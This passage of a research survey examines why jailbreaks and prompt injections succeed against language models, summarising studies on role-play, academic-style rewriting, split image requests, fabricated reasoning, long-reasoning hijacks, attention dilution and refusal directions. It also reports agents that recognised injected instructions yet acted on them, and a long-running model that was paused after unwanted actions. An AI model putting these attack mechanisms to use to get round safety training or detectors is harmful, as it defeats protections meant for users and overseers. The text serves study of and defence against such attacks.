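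Tests before release can also miss problems that appear only in long sessions. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described pausing internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not revealed. The company then used those failures to build new tests and began monitoring whole sessions. Its main concern was that a persistent model has more chances to take unwanted actions, which can happen even if its refusals do not weaken during a session.

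## Are role-play and nested tasks forms of distraction?

Many attacks on language models are much shorter than a book. Some put a harmful request inside a story or have the model play a character, and others mix the request with unrelated tasks. Researchers often call such attacks distraction or overload, but they use these words for three different explanations of how the attacks work.

The surrounding text may conceal the request, so the model does not recognise it as harmful. It may give the model other work, which leaves less capacity for checking the request. Or it may reframe the request, so the model reads it correctly but treats it as something acceptable, such as a line in a novel. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

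| Question | Concealment | Load | Reframing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the attack stronger? | Making the request harder to recognise | Making the other work harder | Making the request look more legitimate |
| What if the request stays whole and plain? | The model refuses | The model may comply | The model may comply |
| What happens to harmless tasks? | The model overlooks those in the same disguise | The model does them worse | The model does them normally |

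An attack can combine all three, so a high success rate doesn't show which of them made it work. Experiments that change only one feature of an attack are more informative.

### Attacks named after overload

In *Cognitive Overload*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) borrowed the idea of limited mental capacity from psychology. They got Llama 2 and ChatGPT to answer harmful requests by using several languages, veiled wording, or questions that required reasoning from an effect back to its cause. Despite the paper's title, these inputs mostly change how the request looks rather than add a separate task. Veiled wording conceals the request, and a question about causes may look like an ordinary inquiry. Zeguan Xiao and colleagues (2024) also cited the distractibility of language models, but their attack concealed the harmful content and reframed the task.

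*Cognitive Overload Attack* (Upadhayay, 2024) applies cognitive load theory more literally. As Shah and colleagues describe it, the attack gives a model demanding tasks, such as coding problems, before the harmful question. Upadhayay reports success rates of up to 99.99% on models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates don't establish that cognitive load is why the attack worked. Showing that would require comparing hard tasks with easy ones of similar length.

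In *InfoFlood*, Yadav, Jin and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests in dense, academic-sounding language and allowed repeated attempts. They tested 50 requests on models from 2024 and early 2025, and the attack succeeded on 96% of them with GPT-4o, 86% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 100% with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers attribute this to "information overload", but two of their results fit other explanations better.

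Success peaked at about 190 to 270 words and declined in longer versions, whereas more words should mean more load. (Very long versions may also have made the models worse at answering.) The second finding comes from Llama's internal activations. Yadav and colleagues measured how far apart different kinds of request were in the model's last layer, using a distance that is 0 when two sets of activations point the same way. Harmless requests were on average 0.59 from the original harmful ones but only 0.20 from the rewritten ones. Activations also reflect length and style, so these distances don't prove that Llama took the rewritten requests for harmless. But concealment or reframing would produce this pattern, whereas overload gives no particular reason to expect that a model would represent harmful requests as harmless ones.

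Some rewritten requests hid their purpose so well that the answers were harmless too, a risk for any attack that relies on concealment.

### Role-play and specialist settings

Role-play gives a model a character to speak as, and nested fiction puts the request inside several layers of story. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried 30 attacks on 32 harmful requests. A popular role-play prompt got GPT-4 to answer 75% of the requests, but Claude v1.3, another leading model of 2023, answered none. This difference suggests that these attacks don't work through load, which should affect models of similar ability about equally.

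Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and it apparently learned to reject the role-play itself instead of judging what the character had to do. The result suggests that this attack depends on how a model interprets the fictional setting, which training can change without increasing the model's capacity.

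Specialist settings still worked on models from late 2025. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) surrounded harmful requests with specialist research material and tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It reports average success rates above 96% for each of several research topics, and offers dilution as one reason. If dilution were the main reason, unrelated text should have worked at least as well as the research material. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fulfilled none of the plainly worded requests that Fu and colleagues hid in unrelated books. The two studies differ in more than the surrounding text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

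### Pieces of a request among distractors

Some attacks on models that accept images split a request into innocent-looking pieces and show them among other pictures. *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Distraction Hypothesis" to explain why this works, which is that complex images weaken the model's defences by giving it more to process. The table shows the paper's results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 750 harmful requests.

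| What the model saw | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The whole request as an image | 3.2% |
| The request in three pieces | 18.8% |
| Three pieces and nine images of random noise | 20.0% |
| Three pieces and nine copies of one picture | 24.7% |
| Three pieces and nine pictures similar to the request | 32.5% |
| Three pieces and nine contrasting pictures | 43.7% |

Splitting the request raised the attack's success rate before the researchers added any distractors, which is evidence of concealment. Nine images of noise had almost no effect, so the content of the extra images mattered much more than their number. Yang and colleagues conclude that only images rich in information distract the model. This would fit a load explanation if rich images take more work to process, but then the same images should also make GPT-4o worse at harmless tasks.

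Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, replaced the pictures with images of written questions about science and culture. Across six models from 2024 and 2025, the attack succeeded on between 44% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 64% (GPT-4.1 mini) of the same 750 requests. When the researchers kept the distractors but left the request whole, the attack consistently failed. If the nine irrelevant questions had overloaded the models, some whole requests should have got through. But splitting the request into pieces also failed without distractors, so the distractors must have helped keep the models from putting the pieces together.

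In the Qwen3-VL family, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 48% to 53% to 58%. If the attack works by overloading the model, and larger models have more capacity to spare, the rate should have fallen instead. But larger models may also be better at turning the pieces into a useful answer.

### Should the distractors be related to the request?

Chen and colleagues found that the questions least related to the request made better distractors than random ones. Yang and colleagues similarly found that contrasting pictures worked better than similar ones. But in Shah and colleagues' long-context experiments, related text weakened Llama's refusals far more than unrelated text did.

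The most likely reason for the conflict is that one kind of attack split the request and the other left it whole. A split request fails if the model infers the whole request from the pieces. A distractor on the same subject could help it do so, and Chen and colleagues suggest that some of their random questions did. Unrelated distractors would therefore conceal a split request better. The long-context attack did not hide the request, so related text could not expose it and could instead make it look like part of a lesson.

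The experiments are not exact opposites, however. The long-context study used web-page code as its unrelated text, and Chen and colleagues compared the least related questions with random ones, not with harmless questions on the same subject as the request. A better test would combine both whole and split requests with the same related and unrelated text. Related text should make whole requests more successful and split requests less successful. The explanation would be wrong if one kind of text worked better for both.

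### Hiding a request in an average

Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, give concealment a mathematical form. They consider a harmful request that an attacker has combined with harmless tasks, such as translating a sentence. A safety classifier gives each task a probability of being harmful, and the central quantity is the average of these probabilities:

r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

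Here k is the number of tasks, including the harmful one, and pᵢ is the probability for task i. Tian and Tandon compare r with ρ, the average over a larger collection of tasks from which the attacker could have chosen. If r equals ρ, an observer's estimate of the probability that the sender has a harmful purpose is the same before and after seeing which tasks the attacker chose. They call this prior–posterior matching.

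In one example, the classifier gives a harmful request a probability of 0.9975. Adding one harmless task lowers the average to about 0.50, and adding three lowers it to 0.25. The experiments used a ρ of about 0.10, on the assumption that a tenth of tasks are harmful. A typical request needed almost nine harmless tasks to bring the average down to that level.

The formula assumes that the observer considers each task equally likely to be the sender's real purpose. A careful reader would not reason this way, because someone who asks for nine translations and a bomb recipe is still asking for a bomb recipe. The formula defines dilution for an observer who averages across tasks, but it does not show that a language model does so.

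Their experiments, on small models from 2024 and 2025, suggest that the average is at most part of the explanation. Qwen3-4B fulfilled 3 of 100 harmful requests when each was presented alone. When each request was combined with one harmless task and tried in 20 differently composed inputs, at least one attempt succeeded for 86 of the 100. The attack therefore succeeded while the average was still far from ρ. The wording also mattered when the tasks, and so the average, stayed the same. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version with different post-training, the attack eventually succeeded for 73% of the requests when one model wrote the inputs and 57% when another did.

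These rates also make the attack look more reliable than it was, because they reflect the best of many attempts. With up to five added tasks, each request had 101 chances to succeed. The typical combined input was less useful to an attacker than the request alone. The researchers scored how fully each answer carried out the harmful request, from 0 to 1, and adding one harmless task lowered the average in all six models they scored. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.23 to 0.11, and then to 0.06 with five added tasks.

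### Extra tasks for reasoning models

The most direct way to test load is to vary how hard the extra work is. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They studied prompt injection rather than refusal, planting a second task in the input with an instruction to give it priority. The planted task always conflicted with the original, so a model could not do both. The table shows accuracy on the original task for two models from 2025.

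| Planted task | DeepSeek-R1, knowledge questions | DeepSeek-R1, using tools | Qwen3-4B, using tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 50% | 56% |
| An instruction with no problem to solve | under 1% | 46% | 57% |
| Simple arithmetic | under 1% | 38% | 53% |
| Competition mathematics | under 1% | 22% | 43% |
| Programming | under 1% | 9% | 40% |
| Logic puzzle | under 1% | 20% | 35% |

On knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 failed just as badly when given simple arithmetic as when given competition mathematics, and even an instruction with no problem to solve was enough to make it fail. The model followed the wrong instruction because it failed to identify whose instructions it should follow, not because it had run out of capacity.

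The tests of tool use give better support to load as an explanation. An instruction alone did little harm in these tests, but demanding problems did a lot. DeepSeek-R1's output grew from about 350 tokens to about 4,000 when the planted task was programming, so it evidently worked on the problem at length. Other models were affected much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also from 2025, scored 55% on tool use with no planted task and at least 52% with every kind of planted task.

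These experiments show that extra work can draw a model away from what the user wants, but they did not test whether it makes a model less likely to refuse. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, an attack that puts a long stretch of harmless reasoning before a harmful request, is more relevant to that question.

### Conflicts and gaps in training

Wei and colleagues explain jailbreaks without supposing that any capacity runs out. They blame two weaknesses in how developers train models.

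One explanation is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. When Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 not to use the usual wording of a refusal, it answered 25% of their harmful requests. When they reversed the instructions but kept the format, it answered none. The two inputs gave the model similar amounts of work, so the difference must come from the content of the instructions. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts claims of an educational or research purpose in the same category, because they appeal to the goal of being helpful.

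The other weakness is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. GPT-4 answered 34% of harmful requests in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it could not read them. The more capable model was more vulnerable, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on cognitive load.

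Wei and colleagues also put distraction in this category. GPT-4 answered 44% of harmful requests when each was mixed with several unrelated ones, and Claude v1.3 answered 47%. When the harmful requests were sent alone, GPT-4 answered 3% and Claude v1.3 answered none. Wei and colleagues suggest that safety training had not included such mixed inputs. The image attacks may exploit a similar gap, since Chen and colleagues found that theirs were much less effective when the models received the same material as ordinary text.

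This account competes with load but is compatible with reframing. Reframing describes how a model misjudges a particular request, while gaps and conflicts in training could explain why the model is vulnerable to that misjudgement. The account's weakness is that it can fit almost any successful attack, since the attack must have found some input that safety training did not cover well, and outsiders rarely know what the training covered. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because developers keep these details private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the account a prominent hypothesis but says the reasons for such failures are not well enough understood.

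### Mistaking who is speaking

A model receives everything as one stream of text, with markers showing whether a passage comes from the developer, the user, a tool such as a web browser, or the model's own earlier reasoning. These sources have different authority. For instance, a model should act on its own conclusions but not on a command in a web page. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models judge where a passage comes from largely by how it sounds, so an attacker can give text the authority of a source by imitating that source's style.

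They tested this by adding fabricated reasoning, in the style of the model's own, to 313 harmful requests. Without the added reasoning, six OpenAI models from 2025 each fulfilled at most 4% of the requests. Adding it raised the success rate to over 80% on three of the models and to between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models.

Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the plausibility of the argument made little difference. But when the researchers rephrased the fabricated reasoning to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. Both versions left the request in plain view and involved a similar amount of work, so neither concealment nor load explains the drop.

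To see how a model represents the source of a text, Ye and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from the model's internal activations. They placed identical passages of web text inside each kind of source marker, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. When they applied the probes to a conversation about gardening, the model's representation followed the style of the text rather than its markers. The probes gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with markers that attributed it to the user.

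The strength of the confusion also predicted whether an attack would work. Ye and colleagues ranked 626 attempts by how strongly the model represented the fabricated text as its own reasoning. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-ranked group and 90% in the highest. Part of this gap comes from pooling the original and rephrased versions, which differed in both style and success rate.

A second test avoids that problem. It used 1,000 prompt injections against an agent, all with the same planted command but with different text introducing it. The injections succeeded 2% of the time when the model represented the command least strongly as coming from the user, and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly. The relationship held even among injections that made the same claim about who was speaking. The probes covered only four models, none with more than 120 billion parameters, so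 larger models may be better at telling sources apart.

Role confusion may also contribute to the effects of length. The probes showed that the later a passage came in the context, the less strongly the model represented it as the developer's instructions, even when the researchers inserted the correct markers. A long set of instructions could therefore lose authority without any distraction.

### Attention or reasoning?

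Role-play, nested fiction, specialist settings and fabricated reasoning resemble misdirection that acts on reasoning, as in the French Drop. The model processes the request well enough to answer it but misjudges what kind of request it is or who is speaking. InfoFlood probably belongs in this group too, although its name suggests overload.

Attacks that plant a task for a reasoning model most closely resemble misdirection of attention, as when a magician keeps a spectator busy counting face cards. But only the results on tool use clearly support the comparison, because on knowledge questions the models obeyed an instruction they should have ignored.

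Split requests fall between the two. The model reads every piece, as a spectator may see every move of a trick, but does not detect the request that the pieces form together. Unrelated distractors might prevent detection by drawing attention away from the pieces or by making the input look like a harmless quiz. Success rates cannot show which explanation is correct, but measurements inside the model might.

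## What happens inside a model when such an attack works?

Refusal dilution is the claim that as harmless text fills the context, a model's attention heads give a harmful request less weight, which weakens the model's refusal signal and lets the model comply. Researchers can test this by examining the model's internals, but each step needs its own evidence. Attention to the request could fall without weakening the refusal signal, and the model could comply for some other reason.

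### How much weight can long text take?

Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens, and one attention head gives each of them a score 2 higher than every other token in the context. The request's share of that head's weight is then

share = m · exp(g) / (m · exp(g) + n)

where m is the number of tokens in the request, g is their lead in score, and n is the number of other tokens. Because exp(2) is about 7.39, the request counts for about 148 in total and each other token counts for 1.

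| Other tokens | Request's lead in score | Request's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 60% |

When the rest of the context grows a hundredfold, the request keeps the same share of attention only if its attention score rises by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) relative to the other tokens' scores.

Real attention heads differ from this example in several ways. The other tokens' scores vary, and many heads put much of their weight on the first token of the context, whatever it is. A single added token that scored 9.2 above the rest would take about as much weight as 10,000 ordinary ones, so the content of the added text can matter more than its length.

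Scores also change with the context, because earlier text alters the vector from which a head computes a token's query and key. Training on long documents can make a head give relevant tokens a much larger lead than 2. Some heads can attend only to a window of recent tokens, so text outside the window cannot draw their attention away from a request inside it, but a request outside the window gets no attention from them.

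Recent models can evidently handle far more text than the example suggests, since GPT-5.5 answered benchmark questions about as accurately after 10,000 tokens of made-up words as without them. Either the relevant attention heads still gave the question enough weight, or a small share of the weight was enough.

The arithmetic also applies to the request as a whole, so it cannot explain why a successful attack weakens refusal more than it weakens the model's understanding of what the user wants.

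### Does attention leave the request?

Hu and colleagues express the change in each head's weight on a harmful request, measured from the last input token, as an attention rate:

attention rate = weight on the request during the attack / weight on the request alone

A head with an attention rate of 0.3 gives the request 30% of the weight it would give if the request stood alone.

In the main experiment, a program added 60 tokens to each of 100 harmful requests and kept revising those tokens to make the model more likely to comply. On Gemma2-9B, a 2024 model, the median attention rate across heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 as the program revised the tokens. It also fell on three other small models from 2023 and 2024.

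The added text was 60 tokens long throughout, so its length cannot explain this fall. If all the other scores stayed the same, a head's attention rate would equal the share of its weight that did not go to the added text. On that assumption, the added text took 20% of a typical head's weight at the start and 70% at the end. Length could account for the initial 20%, but the increase to 70% depended on which tokens the program had chosen.

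Two other attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking, showed the same relationship. Hu and colleagues replaced some of the surrounding text with a placeholder letter. The more of the original text they kept, the lower the attention rate was and the more often the attack succeeded. Two existing defences, which alter the input, raised the attention rate and made attacks fail more often.

In these models, loss of attention to the request and compliance occur together, but this does not show that one causes the other. Every one of these changes also altered what the input said, and text that makes a model comply for some other reason might draw attention away from the request as a by-product. Attention Sharpening, a defence based on this finding, does not establish the cause either, because the researchers say it could also work by making the model overlook the request.

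Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested causation more directly. They took 1,000 successful attacks of the same type on Gemma2-2B and blocked the last few tokens of the input from drawing on the attack text. Nearly all the attacks then failed. When they instead blocked the attack text's influence on other parts of the input or answer, the attacks failed only occasionally.

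This is good evidence that these attacks depend on attention to the added text, but weaker evidence that they depend on *lost* attention to the request, because the experiment changed both. An attention head's weights sum to one, so when the researchers blocked the attack text, the weight on that text went back to the request and the other tokens. The attack text was also a short, meaningless string, and a long passage of ordinary prose might work differently.

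### Do attention weights explain behaviour?

Researchers disagreed about what attention weights can explain before anyone used them to study jailbreaks. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace compared the weights in several text-processing models with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed the word. The results often differed. Jain and Wallace also found very different sets of weights that left a model's prediction almost unchanged, and they concluded that the original weights could not be singled out as the reason for it.

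Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each example, which no trained model does. When they trained whole models to make similar predictions with different weights, the new weights were a less useful guide for a simpler model than the originals. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. On some tasks, though, models did just as well with equal weights for every word, so the learned weights could explain little there.

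Both papers studied an older kind of network with a single layer of attention. The problem is harder in a transformer, because by the later layers each token's vector also contains information from the tokens before it. A head that gives little weight to the words of a request may still get information about the request from other tokens.

A large weight can also have a small effect. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their values are single numbers, 1 and 30. The first token contributes 0.9 to the head's output and the second contributes 3, which is 77% of the total. In 2020 Goro Kobayashi and colleagues found this in BERT, an earlier transformer. Its heads often gave large weights to punctuation and separator tokens whose value vectors were so small that they added little to the output.

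Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured contributions, which combine each attention weight with the vector it multiplies. Their results agreed with Attention Slipping. In some layers of Gemma2-2B, the attack text supplied nearly all of the attention output at the last input token, and the request's contribution almost disappeared. For this type of attack, at least, the drop in attention to the request is not just an artifact of measuring weights.

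Nobody has settled the original dispute, partly because the two sides expect different things from an explanation. Current work on attacks mostly uses attention weights as a clue, then checks them by measuring contributions or changing the model's internals. Weights can still be useful for prediction. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found that, on two models from 2026, an attention-based score distinguished harmless inputs from successful prompt injections better than from failed ones. This correlation could hold whether the shift in attention caused the injections to succeed or merely accompanied their success.

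### The refusal direction

Even a well-measured loss of attention matters only if it affects refusal, so researchers need a way to measure refusal inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues provided one in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

For each model, they recorded the internal activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

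r = average activation for harmful instructions − average activation for harmless instructions

This gave them a candidate direction for every layer and token position. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

Suppose an activation consisted of only two numbers and averaged (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference between these averages would be (4, 0), so the refusal direction would involve only the first number. An activation's refusal component is how far it extends in that direction, which here is its first number. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the refusal direction usually involves many of them.

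Arditi and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the component along this direction from activations throughout a model, it refused far fewer requests and gave unsafe answers. When they added the direction while a model processed harmless requests, it refused those too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

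Later work has found more than one direction for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Refusals based on safety or content policy resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model cannot do. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that a family of directions can control refusal.

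Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness direction is clearest at the end of the user's instruction, while the refusal direction is clearest at the tokens that follow. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A fall in the refusal component therefore does not prove that the model has stopped detecting harm.

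### Long reasoning and the refusal signal

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) proposed refusal dilution to explain an attack in which a model reasons at length about a harmless puzzle before it answers a harmful request. They first varied how long s1-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, reasoned about 100 harmful requests. It complied with 27% when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned naturally, and 80% when they prompted it to reason longer.

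The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but this experiment is a poor test of dilution because it apparently involved no puzzle, so the extra reasoning was probably about the harmful request. The instruction to reason at length may also have encouraged the model to continue with the task.

Fu and colleagues found the opposite with gpt-oss-120b, which fulfilled fewer harmful requests when it reasoned more. Training could explain the difference if only one of the models had learned to use its reasoning to consider safety. Zhao and colleagues also tried their full attack on 50 requests with GPT-5-mini, another 2025 model, at three settings of reasoning effort. It succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high, showing no clear trend. However, the effort setting does not directly determine how long the model reasons.

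Zhao and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model. They first confirmed that it has a refusal direction. Removing the direction raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it reduced compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then put the same puzzle before harmful and harmless requests and cut off the puzzle reasoning at six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens.

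The refusal component stayed near zero until about layer 15. In later layers it was lower after longer reasoning, for both plainly harmful requests and disguised ones. It changed little for harmless requests, which suggests that long reasoning does not shift all activations equally. But harmless requests produce little refusal signal anyway, so there was also less of it to reduce.

This supports the claim that long, harmless reasoning can weaken a model's refusal signal. To find out whether attention was responsible, the researchers calculated a ratio for each head:

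attention ratio = weight on the harmful request / weight on the puzzle prompt

The ratio of attention on the request to attention on the puzzle prompt fell as the reasoning grew longer, mainly in layers 15 to 35. Dilution alone would not lower this ratio, although Zhao and colleagues take the fall as evidence of dilution. Both weights have the same denominator in the softmax formula, so it cancels out. If the request counted for 148 and the puzzle prompt for 100, the ratio would be 1.48, and 10,000 further tokens would leave it at 1.48. The scores themselves must therefore have changed in favour of the puzzle.

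That would not be surprising in a model that has just spent thousands of tokens on the puzzle. This explanation depends on competing relevance rather than length alone. Ordinary dilution could also have happened, but it would not show up in this ratio.

The researchers then selected the 60 heads in those layers whose attention ratio fell most consistently as reasoning grew. Switching off six of these heads reduced the refusal component more than switching off six randomly chosen heads. The selected heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers.

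The experiment shows that these heads support refusal, but not that their loss of attention caused the model to comply. Switching off a head removes everything it does, whereas long reasoning only shifted some of its attention. The researchers also measured how switching off the heads affected the refusal component, not how often the model complied.

The random heads are also a weak comparison. Heads that attend to the request may support refusal even if they don't lose attention during long reasoning, so a fairer comparison would use heads that start with the same attention to the request but keep it as the reasoning gets longer. The most direct test would keep the long reasoning and restore the selected heads' original attention to the request. If the model then refused again, that would be convincing evidence that the loss of attention had stopped it from refusing.

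### Signals of harm that survive an attack

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, found that signs of harm change unevenly across a model during an attack. They should fade throughout the model if the attack worked by drowning out the request. The paper concentrates on Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024). From about 10,000 attack attempts, the researchers kept the cases in which a model refused the plain request but fulfilled the attacked version, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

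Researchers measured how strongly the output of each attention head up to the middle layers pushed the model toward refusal. They then picked out the heads that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests and checked how the attacks affected them.

| Effect of the attacks on the head's refusal signal | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Where most of these heads are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 43 heads | 80 heads | Not reported |
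| Weaker | 20 heads | 21 heads | Layers 0 to 3 |
| Stronger | 19 heads | 17 heads | Layers 5 to 12 |

Yin and colleagues also traced each head's signal back to the tokens it came from. The attack text lowered the signal by about 1.5 standard deviations in the early heads whose signal weakened, and raised it by about the same amount in the later heads whose signal grew. It therefore worked against refusal in the early heads and in favour of it in the later ones. Text that merely diluted the request would take attention weight from it but contribute roughly nothing to the signal itself.

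The same measurements complicate the claim that the later heads still registered the harm. The request itself contributed almost nothing to the signal in either set of heads, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero, so the later heads were responding mainly to the attack text. They may have registered the input's resemblance to a jailbreak rather than the danger of the request.

Compared with a plain harmful request, a successful attack also reduced the average size of the mid-layer activations by 44% in Llama 2 and 28% in Llama 3. Switching off the later heads reduced what remained by another 18% and 14%, respectively. These averages count pushes toward and away from refusal alike, so they measure how active the heads were, not how close the model came to refusing.

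Yin and colleagues tested whether the early heads affect behaviour by pushing the heads' outputs away from refusal while the model processed plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95% on Llama 3 and 82% on Llama 2. Changing all the early heads they had identified raised it to 99.5% and 84%, compared with 4% and 10% for the same number of random heads.

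This experiment goes further than the one on Qwen3-14B because it measured compliance. But it still used an artificial change, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may succeed in other ways. Larger models may also require changes to more heads. In a test of only 50 requests on Llama-3-70B, changing eight heads had almost no effect, and it took about 40 to reach a success rate above 95%.

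In both Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal weakened when an attack was likely to work. The weakening began in different places, since the important heads were in the first few layers of the Llama models but in the middle of Qwen3-14B. The attacks also differed, and none of those on Llama made the model reason at length about a puzzle, so a single mechanism may not explain both findings.

Yin and colleagues used the surviving signals to build a detector. Just before the answer begins, it measures how strongly many parts of the model push toward refusal. It compares each measurement with its usual value for harmless inputs, averages the highest results, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The detector needs example inputs to choose these parts and set the threshold, but no further training.

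They evaluated the detector on ten sets of harmful and harmless prompts, using a score that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With Llama-3-8B, the detector averaged 0.888, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals and 0.880 for WildGuard, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. The gap was much larger with Gemma-2B, where refusals scored 0.470 and the detector scored 0.853. In many cases, the model's internals contained usable evidence of harm even though the model did not refuse.

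The detector has two important weaknesses. With Llama-3-8B, it wrongly flagged 58% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because safety systems often reject them, while the model itself wrongly refused 67%. With Llama-2-7B, the detector did slightly worse than the model's own refusals on two of the three sets of attacks. Because the detector averages hundreds of parts of the model, its success is little evidence about the later heads in particular.

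A detector can even identify jailbreaks from features unrelated to safety. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produce clearly different internal patterns in several models, including base models, which have not been trained to refuse. Activations in these models can differ because of a prompt's topic or style, so a difference is not necessarily a sign of a safety mechanism. They also caution that a layer where the difference is clear does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

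### Recognition without resistance

Models that write out their reasoning give more direct evidence of whether they recognise an attack. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injections in simulated agent tasks such as handling email and bank payments. They trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether the last thing it had read contained an injection. Across eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on tasks, attacks and instructions they had not been trained on.

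Gupta and Tembey then examined 634 turns by Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, in which an injection was present and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took a non-defensive action. In another 30.9%, its reasoning did not mention the risk.

The 47% of turns in which the model did not act defensively are hard to explain as failures to notice the injection, because the model had written about the danger before it acted. The failure came between recognising the risk and choosing what to do. The figure is not an attack success rate, because a non-defensive action is not always the one the attacker wanted. It also comes from one small model and excludes any injection that the probe missed.

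The 30.9% is more ambiguous because only the probe indicates that the model registered anything. A person who denies seeing an object can sometimes still guess its features, and the model might likewise have had information about the injection that it did not use. But the probe may have been responding to something else. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that probes trained in the standard way flag most harmless inputs that closely resemble attacked ones. In the usual training data, a probe can pick out attacked inputs by the length, position or format of a text, without detecting the injection itself.

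Dong and colleagues also investigated what their probes were detecting. They asked each model to choose between opposing statements about its situation, and compared its answers with the probe's scores. The statement that there was a risk of prompt injection was not the best match for any of the eight models. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. A model can register an instruction in an email without treating it as an attack, since many emails contain legitimate instructions.

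The ability to tell injected text from other text seems to come from pre-training, because probes worked nearly as well on the base versions of two Qwen models, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. Dong and colleagues suspect that post-training fails to connect this information to the model's actions. When a model's reasoning did contain an effective defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time, which suggests that recognising an injection helps mainly when the model uses that recognition in its plan.

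A comparison between models suggests the same thing. In the three models that best resisted injections, the probe's scores most closely matched statements about whether the injected text was influencing the model's own next step. Attacks succeeded against these models 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Because the comparison covers only eight models, which also differ in size and training, it suggests a possible cause to test in further experiments but doesn't establish one.

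## Which human findings hold for language models?

A language model can behave like a distracted person for a different reason. In that case, findings about people can help predict what the model will do, but remedies that work for people may fail. For instance, load theory predicts that people notice more when their main task becomes easier. An easier task would help a model only if the model had also been short of some capacity.

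### The inattentional gap

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, adapted the gorilla experiment for language models. Shin gave each model a narrow task and checked whether it reported something dangerous that the task did not mention. The same model also received the same item with an open instruction to report everything important. For each item,

gap = R_open − R_task

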